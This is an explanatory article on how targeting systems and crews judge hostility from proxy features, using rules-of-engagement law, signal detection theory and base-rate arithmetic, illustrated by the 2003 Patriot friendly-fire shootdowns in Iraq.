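# How autonomous targeting systems mistake surface features for hostile intent

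## What must a targeting system establish before it fires?

Combat identification is the process of deciding whether a detected object or person is friendly, enemy or neutral before using force. Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The crew of a US Patriot air-defence battery saw the symbol for a missile that homes in on radars on their screen, and the battery's radio query to the jet got no reply. The crew fired within their rules of engagement and killed both men aboard, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

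Weapon systems like Patriot detect an object's speed, heading, shape or failure to reply by radio. A crew or a computer has to work out from those measurements whether the object is an enemy and whether it is about to attack. They can raise a false alarm by judging a friendly or civilian object hostile, or they can miss a real threat by judging a hostile object harmless, which can then kill the people who misjudged it.

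It is hard to know how often false alarms happen. *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) cites estimates that friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, caused 10 to 15% of Allied casualties in the two world wars and nearly 80% of British casualties in the Gulf War of 1991. Bryant and Smith warn that little reliable evidence survives from battlefields. The Gulf War percentage is also hard to interpret because, in a short war in which the enemy inflicts few casualties, friendly fire can cause a very high share of them even if mistakes are rare.

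### The four stages

Bryant and Smith, of Canada's defence research agency, use a four-stage model of combat identification from British research by Dean and colleagues. Detection means establishing that something of potential interest is present. Classification means assigning it to a general class, such as tank or armoured vehicle. Identification means determining whether it is friend, enemy or neutral. Action means choosing what to do about it under standing procedures and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may shoot).

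In the model, a soldier who calls out "T-72" has classified the tank but not identified it, although in ordinary speech we would say he had identified it. Russia and Ukraine both field the T-72, so the type doesn't show which side the tank is on. Bryant and Smith expect soldiers to face this difficulty routinely, because friendly, enemy and neutral groups will use similar or identical equipment and some enemies will deliberately imitate civilians. Better sensors may not solve this. Bryant and Smith (2011) note in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* that technology has greatly extended the range at which troops can detect a target but has not improved their ability to identify it to the same degree.

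Intent is not one of the model's four stages. Knowing whose side someone is on helps predict what they are about to do, but doesn't settle it. An enemy tank may be retreating, and a driver with no allegiance to anyone may be about to ram a checkpoint. In the model, the remaining uncertainty is handled at the action stage, where the rules of engagement apply.

Some class labels seem to establish allegiance and intent as well as type. Unlike "tank", "anti-radiation missile, inbound" leaves very little doubt about either, because there is no peaceful reason for a missile to fly at your radar. Mislabeling the Tornado this way therefore meant getting its allegiance and intent wrong as well as its type.

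### What the rules ask for

The basic US text on this question is the Standing Rules of Engagement, an instruction that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released it, with many passages redacted, after a freedom-of-information request. It is still in use, and *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), an explainer published that March, treats it as the main reference for US forces.

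This instruction defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of them. Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of force, that would impede US forces in their mission. Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and US forces at any level may judge whether a threat is imminent from all the facts they know at the time.

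US forces may fire in self-defence against anyone who commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent, though they should first give a warning and a chance to withdraw where time and circumstances permit. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US troops may attack it without waiting for any hostile conduct. So a system used in self-defence has to establish what someone is doing, while a system used against a declared hostile force has to establish who someone is. Good evidence of one can be poor evidence of the other. A uniform shows membership fairly well but is a bad guide to what its wearer will do in the next ten seconds. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, so they needed evidence of conduct.

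Commanders require positive identification before troops attack people for who they are. This means having the required degree of certainty that the target is lawful. The pocket card that US ground troops carried in Iraq in 2003 required reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict) describes the legal standard in nearly the same terms, as a "reasonable level of certainty" that the target is a valid military objective. Neither standard is expressed as a number. A soldier can perhaps apply it without one, but an engineer who has to set a threshold in software must choose a figure that the law does not supply.

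Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also provides that a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The United States has never ratified the protocol, and the Pentagon long rejected any such duty. Its 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status, but the Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023. Under the revised Manual, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described the presumption as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* and pointed to a new section on feasible precautions for verifying targets. No later revision appears to have replaced this wording.

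Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the Pentagon has gone further than the treaty. The diplomats who drafted Article 50 deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly because several delegations wanted a rule that a soldier could readily understand. Their rule also applies only where there is doubt, which Britain reads as substantial doubt. Nasu and Watts read the revised Manual as making protected status the starting point for everyone, and they worry that this could cause hesitation in combat. A military lawyer writing on practical concerns in the same series objects more narrowly that an adviser cannot tell a commander how much certainty is enough to overcome the presumption.

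The second objection seems harder for anyone building a machine, but the first may support the view it is meant to oppose. A program needs a default when the evidence is thin, and "protected" is one. The treaty's version would require the program to establish first that there is doubt, which is a separate and difficult measurement.

The presumption of civilian status is weaker for objects than for people. Article 52(3) of the Protocol covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, but Nasu and Watts point out that it does not extend to means of transport. Much targeting software looks for vehicles, yet the treaty does not require an attacker who is in doubt about a lorry to presume that it is civilian, only that the people in it are.

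### Why intent has to be inferred

Sensors don't measure anything these tests require. Hostile intent is a fact about what a person plans to do, while radar measures position and movement, a camera records shape and brightness, and a radio receiver detects whether a signal is present.

The Standing Rules introduce their indicators for sea and air operations with the warning that "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent", and they leave commanders to use their best judgment, along with intelligence and political and military factors. The indicators remain mostly secret. In the copy that the Department of Defense released, one line begins that missile-capable aircraft "may display hostile intent when", and the rest of the line is unreadable.

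Whatever follows that "when" has to be something a ship's crew can observe, so it is a proxy feature, a measurable property used in place of the one that matters. US doctrine openly relies on such properties. The Department of Defense's joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), bases the detection, identification and classification of a target on its characteristics. For Patriot, The Cove's *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities*, an article on an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and whether the aircraft was flying as one of a pair.

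A proxy feature is useful only as long as it correlates with the thing it stands for. Radar-homing missiles descend towards the radars they attack, but aircraft also descend towards air bases, and armies put air-defence radars near air bases. There, the angle of descent loses much of its value for telling missiles from aircraft, even when it is measured correctly. Proxy features also fail when an enemy learns which ones the system uses. A system that relies on dress and gait will fail to identify a fighter who dresses and walks like a civilian.

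### What a radio reply can prove

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that checks for a coded reply, though it can seem to report allegiance directly. An interrogator on the ground or in the air sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the friendly aircraft sends the reply. The Ministry of Defence lists five modes, which can be used together or separately; Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code and Mode 4 an encrypted one. Encryption matters because an enemy who could copy the reply could pass as a friend.

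Bryant and Smith describe the same kind of system for ground vehicles, the US Battlefield Combat Identification System, which works at distances from 150 to 5,500 metres. When a gunner uses the laser rangefinder, the system sends an encrypted query towards the target. If the target is a friendly vehicle with the right equipment, it answers and a light comes on in the gunner's sight, all in less than a second. If no answer arrives, the gunner hears a voice message saying that the target is unknown.

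Despite its name, an identification friend or foe (IFF) system can confirm only that a target is friendly, because no enemy carries a transponder that identifies it as an enemy. A target that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a neutral party, or a friend without a working transponder. Terrain can also block the signal, dust can disrupt it, and the questioner's own equipment can fail. "Unknown" is therefore the right label for a target that doesn't reply.

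Silence is still some evidence of hostility, because if nearly every friend answers, an object that fails to answer is more likely to be hostile than it was before the query. The size of that increase depends on how often friends fail to answer, and the Tornado's crew did not know that their own set had a fault. Patriot's criteria correctly listed the lack of a reply as a characteristic of a hostile missile, but a friendly aircraft whose transponder has lost power doesn't reply either.

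### Who or what applies the test

The word "autonomous" does little to distinguish the systems that make these judgements. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The British inquiry described the Patriot battery as operating autonomously because it had no direct voice and data links to its headquarters. It is more useful to ask where a system's criteria come from and who or what acts on its output. A crew can act on the output of written rules or of a trained classifier, and so can a weapon with no crew.

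Patriot identifies anti-radiation missiles by written criteria, which engineers based on the many types available worldwide and programmed into its computer. When the Ministry of Defence inquiry asked why a Tornado had met those criteria, its members could examine them and judge them far too broad for the known threat from Iraq.

A trained classifier has no such list to examine. Developers give a program many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal settings until its labels match theirs. The resulting criteria are spread across a great many numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Much modern automatic target recognition software, which assigns objects in sensor data to classes such as types of vehicle, works this way. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017, used trained classifiers to mark objects in drone video for human analysts. Such a classifier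 may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change, and its output doesn't show whether it has. Even a correct label completes only the classification stage.

Decision-support software supplies information and leaves the decision to a person. The blue-force tracking system that the US Army fitted to vehicles for the Iraq war uses satellite positioning to show friendly units on a screen. Its weakness is much like that of IFF, because an empty spot on the map may hold an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose position is out of date. Bryant and Smith put the typical lag of such systems at several minutes.

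Some weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each one. Israel's Harpy, a drone with a built-in warhead, searches an area for emissions from air-defence radars and dives on a radar when it detects one. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of emission, but not the particular radar. These emissions are a relatively good proxy for a military target, since few civilians operate air-defence radars. But they do not show whose radar it is, and two sides in a war can operate the same model.

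## How does signal detection theory describe the decision to fire?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how to make yes-or-no decisions from unreliable evidence. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) traces it to the military problem of detecting aircraft with radar. The psychologists David Green and John Swets gave the theory its standard form in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Doctors now use it to judge X-ray readings and screening tests. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) lists questions the theory suits, including whether a patient has cancer and "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?"

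### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose an air-defence computer gives every track (an object its radar is following) a score for how much it resembles an incoming missile. Missiles tend to score higher than friendly aircraft, but scores vary within each group. A jet in a steep descent may score higher than a missile that the radar detects poorly. If we plot how often each score occurs, we get one hump for the hostile tracks and another, further to the left, for the rest. The humps overlap, and a score in the overlap could come from either group.

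The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this idea to the nineteenth-century scientist Gustav Fechner, who wondered why people sometimes judge the lighter of two weights to be the heavier. He concluded that the sensation itself varies from one lift to the next, so a person who gets it wrong is reporting a misleading sensation rather than guessing. Similarly, in some false alarms, a crew reads its screen correctly but mistakes a friendly jet for a hostile one because the jet produced a high score.

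To act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold (psychologists usually call it the criterion), which is the amount of evidence required before a track counts as hostile. A hostile track is a hit if it scores above the threshold and a miss if it scores below. A harmless track is a false alarm if it scores above and a correct rejection if it scores below. The hit rate, H, is the share of hostile tracks that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless tracks that do. Bryant and Smith score simulated decisions to shoot or hold fire this way.

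H and F both rise if the crew lowers the threshold, and both fall if the crew raises it. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out that the crew can get more hits and fewer false alarms at once only if the humps overlap less, which requires better evidence.

### Separating the evidence from the threshold

A high hit rate may mean that a system has good evidence, or only that its threshold is low. The theory's main contribution is a pair of measures that tell these apart. The first is sensitivity:

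d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If both humps are bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the humps coincide and the score is worthless. (In medicine, confusingly, "sensitivity" means the hit rate.)

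The second measure gives the position of the threshold:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c is 0, the threshold lies halfway between the two centres. A positive c means a stricter threshold and a tendency to hold fire, while a negative c means a tendency to fire. In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov, H is 93.32% and F is 30.85%. The z-values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. Bryant and Smith use the same formula for c but reverse the meaning of its sign, so readers have to swap the labels in their results.

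The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. The curve starts in the bottom-left corner, where the threshold is so strict that the system calls almost nothing hostile. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs towards the top right, where the system calls everything hostile. Worthless evidence gives a straight diagonal, because the two rates rise equally, while better evidence bends the curve towards the top-left corner. The area under the curve ranges from 0.5 for worthless evidence to 1 for perfect evidence. Swets and colleagues explain this area as the proportion of correct answers a decision-maker would give if repeatedly shown one positive and one negative case and asked which was which.

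The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at that threshold, which is how many times more probable that score is if the track is hostile than if it is not.

A supplier who quotes a hit rate, even with a false-alarm rate, describes only one point on the curve. The buyer needs the whole curve because the threshold will probably have to change once the system is in use. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) argues for testing classifiers across a range of thresholds and base rates, and finds that research at the major machine-learning venues mostly relies on measures at a fixed threshold.

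### How rare enemies spoil good alerts

A system with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2% has a d′ of about 3.7. If it monitored 10,000 tracks, of which 100 were hostile, the base rate (the share of tracks that are hostile) would be 1%. The system would raise an alert on 95 of the hostile tracks and on 2% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 198. Only 95 of the 293 alerts, or 32%, would be right.

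If only 10 of the 10,000 tracks are hostile, the system detects nine or ten of them and raises about 200 false alarms. About 4.5% of its alerts are correct, even though the radar, software and threshold have not changed.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds that the track is hostile, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the alert, give the updated odds. This system is 95 ÷ 2, or 47.5, times as likely to alert on a hostile track as on a harmless one, so prior odds of 1 to 99 become 47.5 to 99, which is again a probability of 32%.

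McClelland works a similar example with a workplace drug test and notes that many experiments have found people ignoring base rates. A crew can easily make the same mistake with a system described as "95% accurate". That figure describes how often the system is right about hostile tracks, but the crew, which doesn't yet know whether the track is hostile, may read it as the chance that the alert on the screen is right.

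Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The system in the first example classifies about 98% of its 10,000 tracks correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would classify about 99% correctly.

### Where to put the threshold

In 1954 three radar theorists, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, derived the threshold that gives the best results on average. In the simplified form that suits this case, a crew should treat a track as hostile when the likelihood ratio of its evidence exceeds

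[(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

where p is the base rate, and each cost is how much worse the error is than the correct decision about the same track. The rarer the enemy, the more evidence the formula requires. The worse a miss would be, the less it requires.

An appendix on cancer screening, the National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, shows how much the base rate matters. It assumes that missing a cancer shortens a patient's life by half a year and that a false alarm does a tenth as much harm. When 10% of those screened have the disease, the required likelihood ratio is 0.9, and the test finds 80% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 17%. When only 1% have it, the required ratio rises to 9.9, and the test finds 42% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. By the same reasoning, a firing threshold that suits a period of frequent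 missile attacks is too low when attacks are rare.

The table below applies the formula to the air-defence system with 100 hostile tracks in 10,000. Every row describes the same sensor, with a d′ of 3.7, and only the threshold changes. The figures assume bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Alerts that are right | Chance that a track exactly at the threshold is hostile | The threshold is best if |
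|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 | 1 | 841 | 11% | 0.2% | a miss is about 580 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% | 2% | a miss is about 46 times as bad |
| High | 73 | 27 | 10 | 88% | 50% | the two errors are equally bad |
| Very high | 51 | 49 | 1 | 98% | 90% | a false alarm is 9 times as bad as a miss |

The last column shows that choosing a threshold also means deciding how heavily to weigh different people's deaths. An engineer who picks a 95% hit rate because it sounds good has treated one miss as equal to 46 false alarms, perhaps without noticing. That weighting might be defensible if the missile would kill a hundred people and a false alarm only led to a second look, but it is much harder to defend if every alert leads to a launch and the false alarms are friendly jets.

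About a third of the alerts in the "low" row are right, but this average can mislead. A track that only just crosses the threshold has a 2% chance of being hostile, and the crew would fire on it too. The law doesn't put a figure on "reasonable certainty", and signal detection theory can't supply one, but 2% can hardly be enough. If a commander required 90% certainty for each track, the system would operate at the threshold in the bottom row and would let about half the missiles through.

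No threshold can make up for evidence the sensor lacks. Suppose the battery moves to a site beside an air base, where friendly jets descend much as missiles do, and d′ drops from 3.7 to 1. To keep catching 95% of missiles, it would have to accept false alarms on 74% of harmless tracks. To keep false alarms at 2%, it would have to let 85% of missiles through. Both results would be intolerable, and any setting in between would only trade one kind of error for the other, so the crew needs another source of evidence or a different site.

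People's thresholds also move, often after a disaster. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but hadn't judged it hostile. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the *Stark*'s miss probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk a false alarm. This is plausible, but two incidents aren't enough to establish it, since the second crew may have had worse evidence.

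### What a missing reply is worth

The same arithmetic shows how much a crew can learn from an aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query. Assume that a hostile aircraft never gives a valid reply, so its probability of silence is 1. If friendly aircraft fail to reply at rate f, the likelihood ratio of silence is about 1/f.

The example again has 10,000 tracks, 100 hostile and 9,900 friendly. If f, the share of friendly tracks that are silent, is 0.1%, about 10 friendly tracks are silent along with all 100 hostile ones, so a silent track has a 91% chance of being hostile. If f is 10%, 990 friendly tracks are silent, and the chance is 9%.

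If a crew believes the first figure when the second is true, nothing on its screen will reveal the mistake, because the silence is the same in both cases. The crew's confidence comes from a belief about how well other people maintain their radios, which the crew may never have had a reason to check.

Small trials won't settle the matter either. If a force queries 300 friendly aircraft and all of them reply, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a silent track would be as likely to be friendly as hostile.

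f should include every cause of silence, not only a faulty transponder. If the interrogator has failed, every friend is silent, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the chance that a silent track is hostile stays at 1%. f should also count neutral aircraft. Airliners do not carry the military's encrypted codes, so if one in five harmless tracks is an airliner, at least 20% of harmless tracks will fail an encrypted query. Silence then raises the chance that a track is hostile only to about 5%.

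The crew would naturally query the aircraft again. This helps if the first signal was lost by chance, perhaps behind a hill. But if the transponder has no power, it will fail to reply again for the same reason, so the second silence adds no evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Repeated queries are one case of a more general problem with combining cues. Suppose every missile descends steeply and heads towards the radar, while 5% of friendly aircraft descend steeply and 5% head towards the radar. Each cue then has a likelihood ratio of 20.

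If the two cues are independent among friendly aircraft, only 5% of 5% of those aircraft will show both, or about 25 of the 9,900. All 100 missiles also show both, so a track with both cues has an 80% chance of being hostile. Each cue multiplies the odds that the track is hostile by 20, so together they raise the odds from 1 to 99 to about 4 to 1.

If the radar is next to a runway, the friendly aircraft that descend steeply are coming in to land, and they also head towards the radar, so the second cue adds no information to the first. All 495 of those aircraft show both cues, and a track with both has a 17% chance of being hostile.

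Each cue alone is equally good in both cases, so testing the cues one at a time would not reveal the difference. Testers have to measure how often friendly aircraft show both cues together, preferably where the system will operate. The answer will often lie between the two extremes. If heading multiplies the odds by only 4 once the crew has allowed for the descent, the chance is 45%.

Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice doubles its effect, and they recommend statistical methods that credit each item only with what it adds. Military engineers know the problem too. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes a way to combine IFF replies, data links, radio emissions and other sources using the rules of probability. The 2009 edition of *STANAG 4162*, NATO's standard for combining identification data, had a chapter on dependencies between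 sources. A newer edition has since replaced it.

A standard can't do much about dependencies that nobody has noticed, and this problem affects people in a control room as well as software. Two officers who both say "missile" may sound like independent witnesses when their screens get their data from the same radar.

### Where the theory runs out

The formula for the best threshold requires a value for the harm each kind of error does, and there is no agreed figure for a dead airman or a carload of civilians. Swets and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker who can't estimate each harm may use the ratio between them instead, which is easier but no less uncomfortable. Any force that sets a threshold acts as though some ratio were right, though some would say that such lives should not enter a ratio at all. Refusing to write the ratio down makes it harder for anyone else to object to it.

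The harm done by a false alarm also varies, since the system may hit an empty drone or a full airliner. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a commuter who looks at the sky and chooses between a bicycle and a car. The commuter loses 10 points for getting wet in light rain and 90 in heavy rain. The best threshold for the average loss is not halfway between the best thresholds for losses of 10 and 90. A planner who is unsure how bad a false alarm would be should therefore average the possible losses before working out the threshold.

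It isn't clear that people follow the formula even when they know the consequences of errors. McClelland cites many experiments in which observers moved their thresholds as those consequences changed, while Lynn and colleagues cite others in which people did not easily adapt to the payoffs. Perhaps people tend to move their thresholds in the right direction but not by the right amount. The standard theory also assumes that an observer's threshold stays fixed. de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, point to mounting evidence that the threshold shifts with the demands of the task. A single value of c for a whole watch may therefore be an average of several thresholds.

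The model also assumes a shape for the humps. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal widths particularly doubtful, and if the widths differ, d′ changes with the threshold and no longer measures the evidence alone. The area under the ROC curve is a safer measure. Errors in the assumed shape matter most at strict thresholds, where the false-alarm rate depends on the rare friendly aircraft with an extreme score. In the bottom row of the table, about one harmless track in 9,000 causes a false alarm. To check that figure directly, a force would need records of tens of thousands of friendly flights.

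It would also need to know what each track really was. Swets and colleagues insist that the system under test must not help decide the right answers, because it would then be judged partly against its own output. This independence is hard to maintain in combat. If a force lists whatever it destroyed as enemy unless someone proves otherwise, its recorded false-alarm rate will be lower than its real one.

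Even good measurements go out of date during a war, because the weather, the traffic and the mix of aircraft can change within a day. A prediction rule loses accuracy on cases that differ substantially from those used to build it. The crew can apply signal detection theory to the new distributions, but must first find out what they are, and usually has only the old ones.

Enemies change the distributions on purpose, whereas the theory's basic form assumes a fixed source of evidence, such as tumours on an X-ray. Suppose 80% of hostile vehicles and 4% of harmless ones drive without lights, so that driving without lights has a likelihood ratio of 20. Once the enemy learns this and all but 8% of its drivers switch their lights on, the ratio falls to 2. Before the switch, seeing lights on cut the odds that a vehicle was hostile by a factor of nearly five, but afterwards it barely changes them.

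The basic form of signal detection theory has two categories and two responses, but combat identification also has to allow for neutrals. Mistaking a neutral airliner for an enemy has different consequences from mistaking an ally for one, and evidence that separates neutrals from enemies may be useless for separating allies from enemies. The mathematics extends to more categories, but it then needs a penalty for every possible confusion, and no single curve can display the result. Adding responses is easier than adding categories. Swets and colleagues describe setting two or three thresholds on the same scale, with higher thresholds for stronger actions. A crew might query a track at one level of evidence, warn it at a higher one and fire only at the highest.

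## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

The US Army used Patriot in the invasion of Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot crews also shot down two friendly jets, the British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Between those dates, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

### The descent into Ali Al Salem

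The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when the Patriot missile hit. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They received no reply to their IFF query and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Scharre (2016) notes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a person approved the launch, as the battery's mode required for each launch.

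The RAF's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and the way the Army used it. One was that the computer used broad criteria to recognise anti-radiation missiles. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis, suggests that the criteria were broad because the Army stations Patriot all over the world, and the system has to recognise many missiles that fly in different ways. As a result, a jet descending towards a runway at the speed and height that the published procedures required also met the criteria.

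The board found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified as a missile. Once the wrong label appeared on the screen, the rules allowed the crew to fire, and they killed two allies.

The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, but included little about the particular missiles Iraq might fire or how to recognise false alarms. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is perhaps its most important finding, because it suggests that waiting would have given the crew better evidence. A landing jet has to level out at some point, while a missile continues towards its target. But waiting would also have let a real missile get closer,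 and the crew believed one was aimed at them.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, which would have left almost no room for delay. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The board's figure of a minute seems more reliable, because its members had witness statements from both countries and shared information with the Army's investigators, whereas Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

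The battery's communications equipment had also not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought more information about the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

The poor communications may also explain why nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. McCarthy points out that without them, the battery could identify aircraft only through Mode 4. The board considered that the missing codes made the accident more likely. Loading them might not have saved the Tornado, though. It most likely failed to respond because of a power failure, and if that disabled the whole transponder, it wouldn't have answered a Mode 1 query either.

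Nobody on the British side knew about the fault. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported nothing wrong. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission, so the transponder may have failed soon after the ground test. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Aircrews had procedures for returning with a failed IFF set but had to know about the failure to follow them, and the board found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

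The last factor was the route the Tornado's crew took, which followed the published procedures for returning to base. The board said the aircraft might have taken a different route if the people who wrote those procedures had considered the Patriot batteries' positions and their missiles' likely paths.

Any one of three safeguards could have prevented the launch: the computer's identification, IFF and the human operator. A single dead transponder weakened all three. The computer's label depended partly on the missing IFF reply, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The crew then judged the aircraft by that label and the same missing reply. The safeguards were therefore less independent than Scharre suggests when he describes the accident as the failure of three separate, independent systems.

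### British and American explanations

US Central Command, which ran the war, announced its own conclusions in May 2004. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that officials said a failure in the Tornado's transponder had caused Patriot to misidentify it. They found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and that nobody had been negligent, and they said nobody would face charges.

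The British agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but they counted both the rules and the transponder among eight factors behind the accident. The American explanation is correct in a narrow sense, since a reply from the transponder would have stopped the launch. But any large air force will have some aircraft with faulty transponders, and a system that may mistake such an aircraft for a missile whenever it descends towards a battery will eventually shoot one down. The British account is therefore more useful for preventing further accidents.

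The Army privately agreed with the British view more than its public statement implied. Hawley quotes the classified report of the Army's board of inquiry into the incidents, which criticised training based on "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

About two days after the Tornado was hit, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired a missile, which hit the radar but hurt nobody.

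In this case the pilot mistook a friendly radar for a hostile one, a potentially fatal mistake that luckily killed no one. A radar that locks on to an aircraft may be about to guide a missile to it, so a lock is a reasonable sign of hostile intent. But it doesn't show whose radar it is, and Patriot radars often locked on to friendly aircraft. Ding (2024) reports in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, that this made pilots afraid to fly in airspace that Patriot covered. The frequent false locks made a lock weaker evidence of a threat, but a pilot who ignored a real one could be dead within seconds.

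### The F/A-18 and the missile that wasn't there

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, as he was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. Published accounts differ on what the Patriot crews had seen.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the shootdown. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch.

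Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile where there was nothing. The launch was also partly an accident. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before anything fired, but the batteries' computers stayed in automatic mode. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at anything the computer classifies as a threat, so the first available launcher fired.

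The missiles were PAC-3s, a newer type that uses its own radar to find its target at the end of the flight and destroys it by hitting it directly. In Hawley's view, the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on White's jet, which happened to be nearby.

Hawley's version explains why operators would mistake a jet for a much faster missile, which, as the Post noted, Central Command's summary did not. If the track was false, they had never judged the jet's speed. The physicist and missile-defence critic Theodore Postol had suggested a similar cause in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). He thought that neighbouring batteries had picked up one another's radar signals and produced false targets, which their computers then matched with real aircraft in the area. John Pike, a defence analyst, told the magazine that the Army had never planned to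 operate so many batteries so close together.

Even so, the question isn't settled, because Postol had no access to the classified evidence and Hawley himself had written in 2007 that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Scharre says Army investigators still did not know why the interceptor had struck the jet. If interference was the cause, the agreement between the two batteries was much weaker evidence than the operators believed, because the same interference could have misled both.

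Blame is also disputed. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command found that soldiers had violated procedures for bringing the launchers to launch status, though its summary gave no details. Hawley says that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he could have ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, and the timing supports him, since White's father told reporters that the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. Central Command ultimately decided against disciplinary action.

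### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

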